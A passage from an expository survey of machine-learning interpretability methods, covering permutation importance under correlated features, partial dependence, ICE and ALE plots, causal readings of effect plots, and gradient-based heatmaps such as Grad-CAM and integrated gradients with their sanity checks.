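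Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, later treated the choice between conditional and marginal scores as a matter of degree, adjusted by a threshold. The choice had only a modest effect in the 2008 study's real-data example, which predicted whether 310 short protein sequences would bind to a target. The few highest-scoring features stood out with either method, while "pol3" rose from 11th to 7th out of 104.

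### When features share the credit

Correlation can also make an important feature look useless. Suppose the outcome equals a standard normal feature that the dataset contains twice, as x₁ and x₂. Removing either copy and retraining doesn't increase the error, so both get a score of 0. Conditional permutation also gives 0, because each copy determines the other's value. Deleting every feature with a score of 0 would therefore remove all information about the outcome.

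Free shuffling doesn't solve this. Every model of the form a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂ predicts perfectly, and the free score of x₁ is 2a²:

| Weights of x₁ and x₂ | Free score of x₁ | Free score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −2 | 18 | 8 |

These models give identical predictions on all real data, yet their scores range from 0 to 18. In the second row, the two scores total half of what a single copy would get. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), a mathematics study that uses permutation importance, warns that the method can underrate correlated features in this way, whereas the telescope study warns about off-data points. Both warnings are correct, and whether the scores are too high or too low depends on the model.

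### Remedies and the questions they answer

The remedies give different numbers partly because they answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Score of x₁ in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Free shuffling | How much worse does this model do if x₁ becomes noise? | 3.62 |
| Conditional permutation | How much does this model depend on what x₁ adds to the other features? | 0.38 |
| Leaving x₁ out and retraining | How much worse is a new model that never had x₁? | 0.19 |
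| Shuffling x₁ and x₂ as a pair | How much does this model depend on the two together? | 3.62 (for the pair) |
| Range over equally good models | How much could a model of similar accuracy rely on x₁? | From 0 to at least 3.62, if a loss of 0.19 is acceptable |

**Conditional permutation** is useful for deciding whether a feature is worth collecting when the others are already available. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. The conditional score of wealth measures only the information in wealth that is not already available from age.

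Plausible replacement values are hard to find. A common method predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases and adds them back to the predictions. In the toy model, this means keeping 0.9x₂ and shuffling only the remainder, which works perfectly. The method can fail when the size of the errors varies from case to case. *LUCID* (2026) describes an example in which the global score is exactly right but the scores for individual cases are wrong. The accuracy of a conditional score depends on how well the features are modelled. On the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues tried two conditional methods, and the score of ZN was 0.72 with one and 54 with the other.

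*xplainfi*, a 2026 software package, lets the analyst choose which other features to condition on when resampling one feature. Conditioning on none gives free shuffling, conditioning on all gives conditional permutation, and conditioning on some is a compromise between the two.

**Leaving a feature out and retraining** avoids off-data points. In the toy model, the best prediction from x₂ alone is 0.9x₂², which has a loss of 0.19, half the conditional score. Hooker and colleagues prove that the same ratio holds approximately for linear regression. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that both methods can badly underrate correlated features, and proposes a score based on small changes to each feature.

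Retraining also tests the training procedure rather than the original model, as Fisher and colleagues point out. The new model may use the remaining features quite differently. Hooker and colleagues used data on hourly bicycle rentals to test a related method that shuffles a feature and then retrains the model. Temperature ranked high with free shuffling alone but low after retraining, probably because the season and other weather data carry much of the same information. A city could forecast rentals without the temperature reading, but the original forest may still have used it.

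It is also hard to tell whether a small score differs from zero. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that standard t-tests are invalid for both conditional and leave-one-out scores, because the variance of the estimate vanishes when a feature adds nothing.

**Scoring correlated features as a group** fixes the problem of duplicates. Shuffling both copies together always gives a score of 2, however the model divides its weights between them. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing or shuffling pairs together and then retraining as the most reliable check they know of, since a joint score can't be calculated from the individual ones. The analyst must choose the groups, though, and the score does not show which member of a group matters.

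The group method in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) looks less promising. It combines a group of features into the weighted average that correlates best with the model's output, then scores that average. But the formula for the score uses only the mean and spread of the feature and of the output. Shuffling a feature breaks its connection to the output but changes none of these values, so the score would stay the same. In the toy model, x₁ would score about 0.13, and so would any standard normal feature unrelated to the output.

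Different models can predict equally well from different features, so Fisher and colleagues measure how much a feature's importance varies across good models. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its loss after shuffling that feature divided by its loss before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. They then search a whole class of models for the lowest and highest reliance among those whose loss is close to that of a reference model. If the highest value is near 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and if the lowest value is large, they all rely on it heavily.

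They applied this to COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. Using data on 3,373 defendants, they looked for models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending with a loss no more than about 10% above the reference model's. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

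This supports the view that race is not the main factor in COMPAS, but it allows for more than a trivial role, because the loss of a model in the range could rise by 56% when race and sex are shuffled. This conclusion also assumes that some good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. The method is hard to apply to neural networks, because computing the range for them was still an open problem when the article appeared.

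### Is free shuffling a mistake?

Some researchers reply that the high scores of correlated features are not an error. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found that free scores were unbiased when no feature predicted the outcome. When some features did, correlated features scored higher, and whether that is a bias depends on the application. In genetics, the higher scores can help, because a cluster of high-scoring correlated markers may show researchers where to look for the variant that matters.

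The reply is strongest when the question is about the model alone. If a sensor fails and sends random readings, the model does receive off-data points, and free shuffling estimates the damage. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race at all also has good reason to shuffle freely. If a model gives equal weight to race and to a perfect proxy for it, the conditional score of race is 0, even though changing race changes every prediction. But Borgonovo and colleagues note that the average squared change in the output under free shuffling is 0 only if the model does not depend on the feature.

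However, this argument supports free shuffling as a test of whether a model uses a feature, and much less as a measure of how important the feature is. The score of 220 for ZN correctly shows that the regression reacts to ZN, but the score is that high mostly because shuffling creates areas that do not exist. A high score also does not show that a feature affects the real outcome. The forests that Hooker and colleagues trained reacted to the second feature even though it had no effect on the outcome.

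An analyst can compute both the free and conditional scores to see whether the distinction matters in a particular case. *TRIP* (2025) presents a statistical test that flags features whose free scores may have been inflated by extrapolation. In its simulation with two correlated features, those features had free scores far above their conditional scores, while the independent features all had similar free and conditional scores.

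## Visualisation: plots of a feature's effect, from 2001

An importance score can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the output. Effect plots show this by drawing the output as a curve over the feature's values. The three most common kinds produce different plots for the toy model.

### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001, in *Greedy Function Approximation*. To draw one for income in a loan model:

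1. Choose a series of incomes, such as 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000.
2. Give every applicant in the data the first income, and leave their other features as they are.
3. Run the model on all these altered applicants and average the outputs.
4. Do the same for each of the other incomes, and join the averages with a line.

For a feature x₁ the curve is

PD(x₁) = average over all cases i of f(x₁, other features of case i).

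This is marginal averaging. In the toy model, f = x₁ × x₂, it gives x₁ times the average of x₂. That average is 0, so the plot is a flat line at zero. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that x₁ has no effect, although changing x₁ changes the output whenever x₂ is not 0.

Friedman claimed only that the average is a useful summary if the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. If the model is the sum of a part that uses only x₁ and a part that does not use x₁, the curve has exactly the shape of the first part. If the model is the product of two such parts, the curve is the first part multiplied by a constant. The toy model is a product, but its constant is the average of x₂, which is zero, so the curve is flat.

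He also considered conditional averaging, but objected that the curve would then include the effects of the other features. In the toy model, the conditional curve is 0.9x₁².

### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which appeared in a journal in 2015, has one curve per case:

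ICEᵢ(x₁) = f(x₁, other features of case i).

The plot has one curve for each case, showing how the model's output changes as the feature x₁ varies and the case's other features stay fixed. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve.

In the toy model, each curve is a straight line through the origin whose slope is the case's value of x₂. If x₂ is 2, the line rises from −4 at x₁ = −2 to 4 at x₁ = 2, and if x₂ is −2, it falls by the same amount. The rising and falling lines cancel out in the average, so partial dependence is flat.

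The same thing can happen with real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on 156 patients from a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points on a standard depression scale, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. It explained only about 40% of the variation in its training data, so these results are better evidence about the model than about how to treat depression.

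Individual curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues also offer a centred version, which shifts all the curves to meet at one end of the plot.

### Accumulated local effects

Individual curves still require the model to evaluate unrealistic combinations of features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning*, proposed a plot that mostly avoids them. A later version, with Jingyu Zhu as co-author, appeared in a journal in 2020. The method is called accumulated local effects (ALE), and works like this:

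1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals that contain about equal numbers of cases.
2. Run the model twice on each case in an interval, once with x₁ at the upper end and once with x₁ at the lower end. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two outputs within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is 0.

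For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, this becomes

ALE(x₁) = ∫ (average of ∂f/∂x₁ over cases with x₁ = z) dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x₁.

In the toy model, real cases with x₁ between 1.0 and 1.2 have an average x₂ of about 0.99. Raising x₁ by 0.2 therefore raises the output by about 0.2 × 0.99, or 0.2, and the curve rises by the same amount. In general, the slope at x₁ is the average of x₂ among real cases with that x₁, which is 0.9x₁. Adding up these slopes gives 0.45x₁² − 0.45.

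Apley discusses the same model and prints a curve twice as high, but his own definition gives 0.45. The general formula for models of this type, derived in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020), also gives 0.45.

| Plot | What it averages | Result for x₁ in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Outputs, over all values of x₂ | 0 |
| Conditional average | Outputs, over plausible values of x₂ | 0.9x₁² |
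| Individual curves | Nothing | One line for each case, with slope x₂ |
| Accumulated local effects | Small changes in output, over plausible values of x₂ | 0.45x₁², up to a constant |

The ALE curve rises half as fast as the conditional average because ALE keeps x₂ fixed each time it compares two outputs, which leaves out the effect of x₂. Among real cases, x₂ tends to rise with x₁. As x₁ goes from 0 to 2, the average output goes from 0 to 3.6, and half of this increase comes from the change in x₂. For a model that ignored x₁ and returned x₂, the ALE curve would correctly be flat.

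### How off-data points enter the curve

Partial dependence relies on the model making sensible predictions for combinations of features that the data do not contain. To calculate the curve's height at x₁ = 2, it uses every value of x₂, including −2. The gap between the features is then 4, which is about 8.9 standard deviations from the mean gap.

The toy model's formula still holds there. But consider a second model that also returns x₁ × x₂ when the features are within 1.5 of each other, and otherwise returns some constant c. The two models differ on fewer than one in a thousand real cases, so no ordinary accuracy test would tell them apart. Yet 69% of the values of x₂ are more than 1.5 away from 2, so the second model's partial dependence at x₁ = 2 is

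PD(2) = 0.70 + 0.69c.

If c is 3, the curve is at 2.8 instead of 0. The data barely constrain c, so its value depends on the type of model and on chance details of training. The ALE curve would hardly change, because very few real cases are near the boundary where the models begin to differ.

Apley found the same problem in trained models. He generated 200 cases with two features that were nearly equal, and an outcome of x₁ + x₂². A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted these data, but its partial dependence plot for x₁ was much too high at low values. The plot included combinations of a low x₁ with a high x₂. The data had no such cases, and the tree's predictions for them were far too large. The ALE plots were close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

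He then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 such datasets. The networks were about as accurate as the noise allowed, explaining roughly 97% of the variation in held-out cases. Despite this accuracy, many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves were good every time.

These examples were designed to be difficult, and the two methods often agree in practice. Apley also trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict which of 30,162 people earned more than $50,000, and the two kinds of plot were nearly identical. The main difference was speed, with each partial dependence curve taking about nine minutes on a laptop and each ALE curve about nine seconds. For a curve with 100 points, partial dependence runs the model 100 times per case, whereas ALE runs it twice per case regardless of the number of intervals.

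Molnar goes a little too far in *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a chapter of his online book, when he writes that a partial dependence plot "cannot be trusted" if features are correlated. Whether correlation makes the plot misleading depends on how the model extrapolates, but readers can't tell from the plot alone whether it is misleading.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, covers all three plots in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO's *Annexe 3* cautions that partial dependence plots may be "misleading when certain features of interest are strongly correlated with other model features" and may "flatten out" uneven effects "to the mean". The advice is sound, but the ICO attributes the first problem to the plots not accounting for interactions, which are different from correlation. An interaction means that the effect of one feature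 in the model depends on another, whereas correlation is a property of the data. Partial dependence describes the model x₁ + x₂ perfectly however correlated the features are, because there is no interaction and the formula extrapolates well. An interaction can flatten the curve even if the features are independent.

In a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, for example, a feature lowered the outcome in half of the cases and raised it equally in the other half, depending on the sign of another, independent feature. The partial dependence plot was roughly flat, but the individual curves formed an X, with half rising and half falling.

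### More than two features

A partial dependence plot can also show two features at once, as a surface or a coloured map. This completely solves the problem for the toy model, because the surface is x₁ × x₂ itself. Friedman considered plots of one or two features the most useful, but wrote that a collection of them can seldom give a comprehensive picture. A model with ten features already has 45 pairs to plot.

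Even plotting every pair of features may miss an interaction. If f = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ and the features are independent with mean 0, every partial dependence plot of one or two features is flat. Individual curves would have different slopes, which would show that features interact, but a reader would still need to find out which ones.

### Objections to accumulated local effects

ALE plots are easy to misread because the curve doesn't show how a large change in a feature would affect any one case. In the toy model, the ALE curve has the same height at x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2, yet moving x₁ from one to the other changes the output by 8 for a case with x₂ = 2. This is because the left side of the curve comes from cases with a low x₂ and the right side from cases with a high x₂. An applicant who wants to know the effect of doubling their income needs an individual curve.

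The same model can produce differently shaped ALE plots on different populations, because the shape also depends on the correlation between features. Grömping illustrates this with the model 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, where x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. For any fixed x₁, the output is a straight line in x₂. The partial dependence plot for x₂ is also a straight line, with a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. The ALE plot is straight only if the features are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, it bends upwards and has a slope of 0.86 at x₂ = 60. With a correlation of −0.9, it bends downwards and has a slope of 0.14 at the same point.

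Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the plot. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, judge an explanation by how well the sum of its curves reproduces the model's outputs. They prove that partial dependence gives the best possible sum when the features are independent, but not when they are dependent. Their ranking of the methods on real data also varied with dependence. In the toy model, the partial dependence curves add up to a constant, with an R-squared of at most 0. The two ALE curves plus the model's average output add up to 0.45(x₁² + x₂²), which has an R-squared of 0.98. The ALE curves summarise very well how the model treats real cases, but they can be very inaccurate elsewhere. At (2, −2), for example, they give 3.6 and the model gives −4.

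Apley himself doubts whether a curve for a single feature means much when features are correlated and interact strongly. He leans towards the ALE curve for the toy model, but calls the debate "largely academic" because anyone studying such a model should also look at the interaction.

ALE also has practical drawbacks. Grömping points out that an ALE plot has no meaningful overall level, so it shows changes in the output but not the output itself. The user must put categories such as occupations in order before the changes can be added up from left to right, and must also choose the intervals. The ICO explains that estimates become unstable if there are too many intervals, and the curve loses detail if they are too wide. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) found that ALE is especially sensitive to the number of cases.

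### Reading a plot as cause and effect

A plot of a feature's effect shows how the model responds to that feature, which may differ from how the world would respond. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The pattern was real, but it would be dangerous to conclude that patients with asthma need less care.

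Zhao and Hastie noticed, however, that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. The curve can therefore show how the real outcome would change, on average, if someone changed the feature, but only under these conditions:

- The model is close to the real relationship between the features and the outcome.
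- The plotted feature does not influence any of the other features in the model.
- The other features block every "back-door path" between the plotted feature and the outcome, which roughly means that they account for all the common causes of the two.

Establishing the last two conditions requires knowledge of the subject, because good predictions are not enough. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…”*, adds that the data must contain enough overlap, meaning that each value of the plotted feature occurs alongside the various values of the others. Too little overlap causes the off-data problem described earlier.

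Zhao and Hastie tried this on the Boston housing data, with air pollution as the plotted feature. They assumed that pollution does not influence the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these features cover the common causes of pollution and house prices. The curves from three types of model suggested that pollution has little effect on prices until it reaches a certain level, at which prices drop. Zhao and Hastie did not claim that the drop was causal, since a missing common cause could also explain it.

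The distance to employment centres illustrates a failure of the second condition. In the raw data, houses farther from the centres cost more. In the individual curves, the predicted price fell with distance, mainly very close to the centres. Both patterns can be correct, because distance may affect crime and other features that influence prices, and the curves hold these features fixed. The curves therefore show at most the direct effect of distance, not its total effect. Zhao and Hastie warn that such plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

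Most of these conditions don't matter if the claim is only about the model's own output, since anyone can change an input and run the model again. Even then, Zhao shows that a causal reading of an ALE plot needs the extra assumption that any correlation between x₁ and x₂ comes from x₁ influencing x₂, not from x₂ influencing x₁ or something else influencing both. A bank that plots income against loan decisions will rarely know whether this holds for its features.

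### Checks that a user can run

**Plots can show where the data are.** Friedman put marks along the bottom of his plots to divide the cases into ten equal groups, so readers can see where a feature has few values. These marks cannot show unusual combinations, such as (2, −2) in the toy model, but a scatter plot of the two features can. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each individual curve at the case's real value. They did this for a neural network that predicted the quality of Portuguese white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted score fell as pH rose and then began to climb. There were no dots on the climbing part, so the network was extrapolating there, probably from the stronger wines.

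*TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, shows both partial dependence and ALE plots because age and time in a job are correlated. Few young workers have been in a job for decades. A difference between the two plots is worth investigating, but it doesn't necessarily mean that partial dependence is wrong. The plots differ in the toy model even though that model extrapolates perfectly. If the plots agree, extrapolation is less of a concern, but both curves are averages and can still hide differences between subgroups. In the simulation with the X-shaped pattern, the true ALE curve would also be flat.

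Grömping proposes splitting the data by ranges of a second feature and drawing a separate partial dependence curve for each range. If the toy model's cases are split by the sign of x₂, the flat line becomes two lines with slopes of 0.8 and −0.8. Splitting also reduces the off-data problem if each curve covers only values of x₁ that occur in its group. Heiß and colleagues mention two methods, REPID and GADGET, that look for regions where the individual curves are more alike. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends splitting the data or adding individual curves to the plot to check for interactions, and advises against using partial dependence when features are highly correlated.

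Differences between individual curves could be noise, because a flexible model can produce curves with different shapes even if the real effect is the same for everyone. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues simulate 19 datasets in which the effect is the same for everyone, retrain the model on each, and mix the real plot in with the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who only guesses has a one in 20 chance of picking out the real one. They judge that the depression plot was easy to identify, but that the evidence for the wine plot was modest.

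Practitioners disagree about whether to draw these plots from the training data or from cases kept out of training. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, the bias from using training data was negligible, and using more cases made a bigger difference. For models that fit their training data too closely, they suggest training several models on different parts of the data and averaging the curves.

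## Visualisation: heatmaps for neural networks, from 2013

Effect plots suit features that mean something on their own, such as income. Image networks commonly take photos of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels in total. A reader would learn almost nothing from an effect plot for the brightness of one pixel. A heatmap scores and colours every pixel for a single prediction, so a reader can check whether a network that labelled a photo "dog" relied on the dog or on the sofa behind it.

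Three widely used methods get these scores from gradients. A gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes, and software can calculate it for all pixels in one backward pass through the network.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed a simple recipe:

1. Run the network on the image and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
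2. Calculate the derivative of that class's score with respect to every pixel value.
3. Drop the signs. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so keep the largest of its three derivatives.
4. Draw the results as an image, with brighter spots for larger numbers.

For images close to the original, the network behaves roughly like a linear formula whose weights are the derivatives. In the toy model, f = x₁ × x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. At the point (2, 1), the scores are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. These scores describe how the output reacts to a tiny change in each feature, rather than how much each feature contributed to the output.

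The difference matters when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature does, then stays at 1 as the feature increases further. If the feature is 2, the derivative is 0 and the feature gets no credit, although nothing else could have produced the output.

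### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works with the last convolutional layer of a network instead of the pixels. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, and each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers that measure how strongly it responds in each part of the image.

1. Run the network and keep all the grids.
2. Calculate the derivative of the class score with respect to every number in them.
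3. Average the derivatives over each grid to get a weight for that grid.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
5. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the result to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob, often over the object. The blob is coarse because many networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Grad-CAM is popular in medicine. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found 47 studies that used an explanation method, 31 of which used Grad-CAM.

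### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to solve the problem of outputs that level off. The user chooses a baseline image, such as a black one, and blends it gradually into the real image. The method calculates the gradient at each stage of the blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

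IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 stages are usually enough. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs. In the example of the network that levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the feature the full credit of 1.

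The result depends on the baseline, as the toy model shows at (2, 1), where its output is 2:

| Baseline | What changes on the way to (2, 1) | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Both features | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| (2, 0) | Only x₂ | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero. Here the output is exactly 0 at both baselines, so this advice doesn't help choose between them. Someone who wants to know why this case differs from one with the same x₁ but x₂ = 0 has a good reason to use (2, 0), even if that point lies outside the data.

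They also want the baseline to contain no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition, though they concede that an image of pure noise would also qualify. The formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however much the network relies on it. In a photo of a black cat, the darkest fur would score zero, but with a white baseline it could score highly.

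The mathematical arguments for integrated gradients concern how to divide the credit once a baseline is chosen, so someone still has to choose one. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and they prove four new versions.

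### Randomising the network

An edge detector, a classic algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a dog in a photo without using the network. A heatmap that outlines the dog can therefore look convincing without showing how the network works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some heatmaps looked strikingly like an edge detector's output, and devised two tests.

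One test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until none are left. The other trains a new network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Both tests compare the original network's heatmap for an image with the other network's heatmap for the same image. If the two are alike, the original heatmap can't be explaining what the network learned.

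Adebayo and colleagues also tested Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. This makes the heatmaps much crisper than those from the plain gradient.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change, even with all weights random | Some change, but the map still marks most of the object |
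| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |

Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the scores keep their signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Once the top layers were random, the signed scores had almost no correlation with the original ones. Without the signs, the maps still looked like the originals, and a bird was recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, because the method multiplies by the pixel values and the image shows through. Dropping the signs therefore hides the part of the map that depends most clearly on the network.

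### Can the randomisation test mislead?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps of trained and untrained networks to the test images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, a map of almost any network should highlight the digit, so two similar maps may both be right.

To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they put two photos side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With an untrained network, Guided Backprop highlighted both photos. With the trained network, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop.

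This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. But the evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and for an ordinary photo of one object, the map still looks much the same whether or not the network is trained.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank explanation methods. They prove that random noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two noise images have nothing in common. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their success on the test may come from that noise.

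Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not react to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a good map should hardly have changed either.

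Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the highest-scoring regions in each map and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat both the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test. They admit that the test is weakened by its use of partly blurred images, which are unlike the training data.

Binder and colleagues still accept a yes-or-no test: a map that stays the same when the network's behaviour changes completely cannot explain that behaviour. Guided Backprop fails this test, and the point about intact layers doesn't account for the failure, because its maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

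Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image model and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which does not follow. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) is more careful and uses the test only as a complementary check.

### Tests against known answers

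A heatmap can depend on the network and still mark the wrong places. One way to check is to compare it with marks made by experts. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) tested seven heatmap methods on networks that detect ten conditions or objects in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference answer. A separate group of radiologists did the same task so that the heatmaps could be compared with human performance.

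Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 27% lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. The networks were excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, yet the brightest point of the map was on the device in only 36% of cases. These errors may be partly due to the coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells that Grad-CAM stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide.

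The results varied a lot between findings. For two of the ten, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result for tumours, with an average overlap of 0.72 between its Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. In the X-ray study, the radiologists' highest average for any finding was also 0.72.

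Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. An accurate heatmap would mark the tube and score badly, even though it exposed a serious fault in the network. An inaccurate heatmap of a good network would also score badly.

Researchers can remove this ambiguity by planting a fault in the network themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain patch. A smiley emoji, for example, made one network answer "bullfrog" for 96% of images. They tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a patch, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little better, if at all, than an edge detector.

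This is stronger evidence against heatmaps than the X-ray study, because the researchers knew what caused the wrong answers. The scoring was a little harsh, since a map that marked only the emoji's eyes would lose points even if the network relied on nothing else. But an edge detector has no information about the fault, so the heatmaps should have beaten it easily.

The test also favoured the methods by giving them images that already contained the patch. Casper and colleagues planted other faults, including one that made a network more likely to label a photo "cicada" if it contained a fork. Someone using heatmaps could find that fault only if they happened to try a photo with a fork in it.

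### Results on newer image networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers take the numbers it computes for each patch in a late layer and arrange them in a grid.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photos for which the exact outline of the main object is known. They checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside a box drawn around the object. For six of the methods, they also measured how much of the map's total heat lay on the object itself. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

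| Network | Brightest point in box, Grad-CAM | Heat on object, Grad-CAM | Heat on object, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (original vision transformer) | 93% | 56% | 40% |
| Swin-B (attention within small windows) | 100% | 51% | 39% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (a cheaper form called linear attention) | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Random map | 61% | 18% | 18% |

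The box test is too easy because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point usually passes. On the stricter measure, none of the six methods put more than 60% of its heat on the object for any network. Some of the heat outside the object may be correct, because networks also use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the heatmap for a photo of a butterfly also highlighted the leaf under it, and they thought this might be right.

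The background is less likely to explain Grad-CAM's collapse on EfficientViT-B2, since VarGrad put 57% of its heat on the object for the same network. Nishankar and colleagues found that linear attention spreads the network's final activity more evenly over the image, which leaves little variation for Grad-CAM to map.

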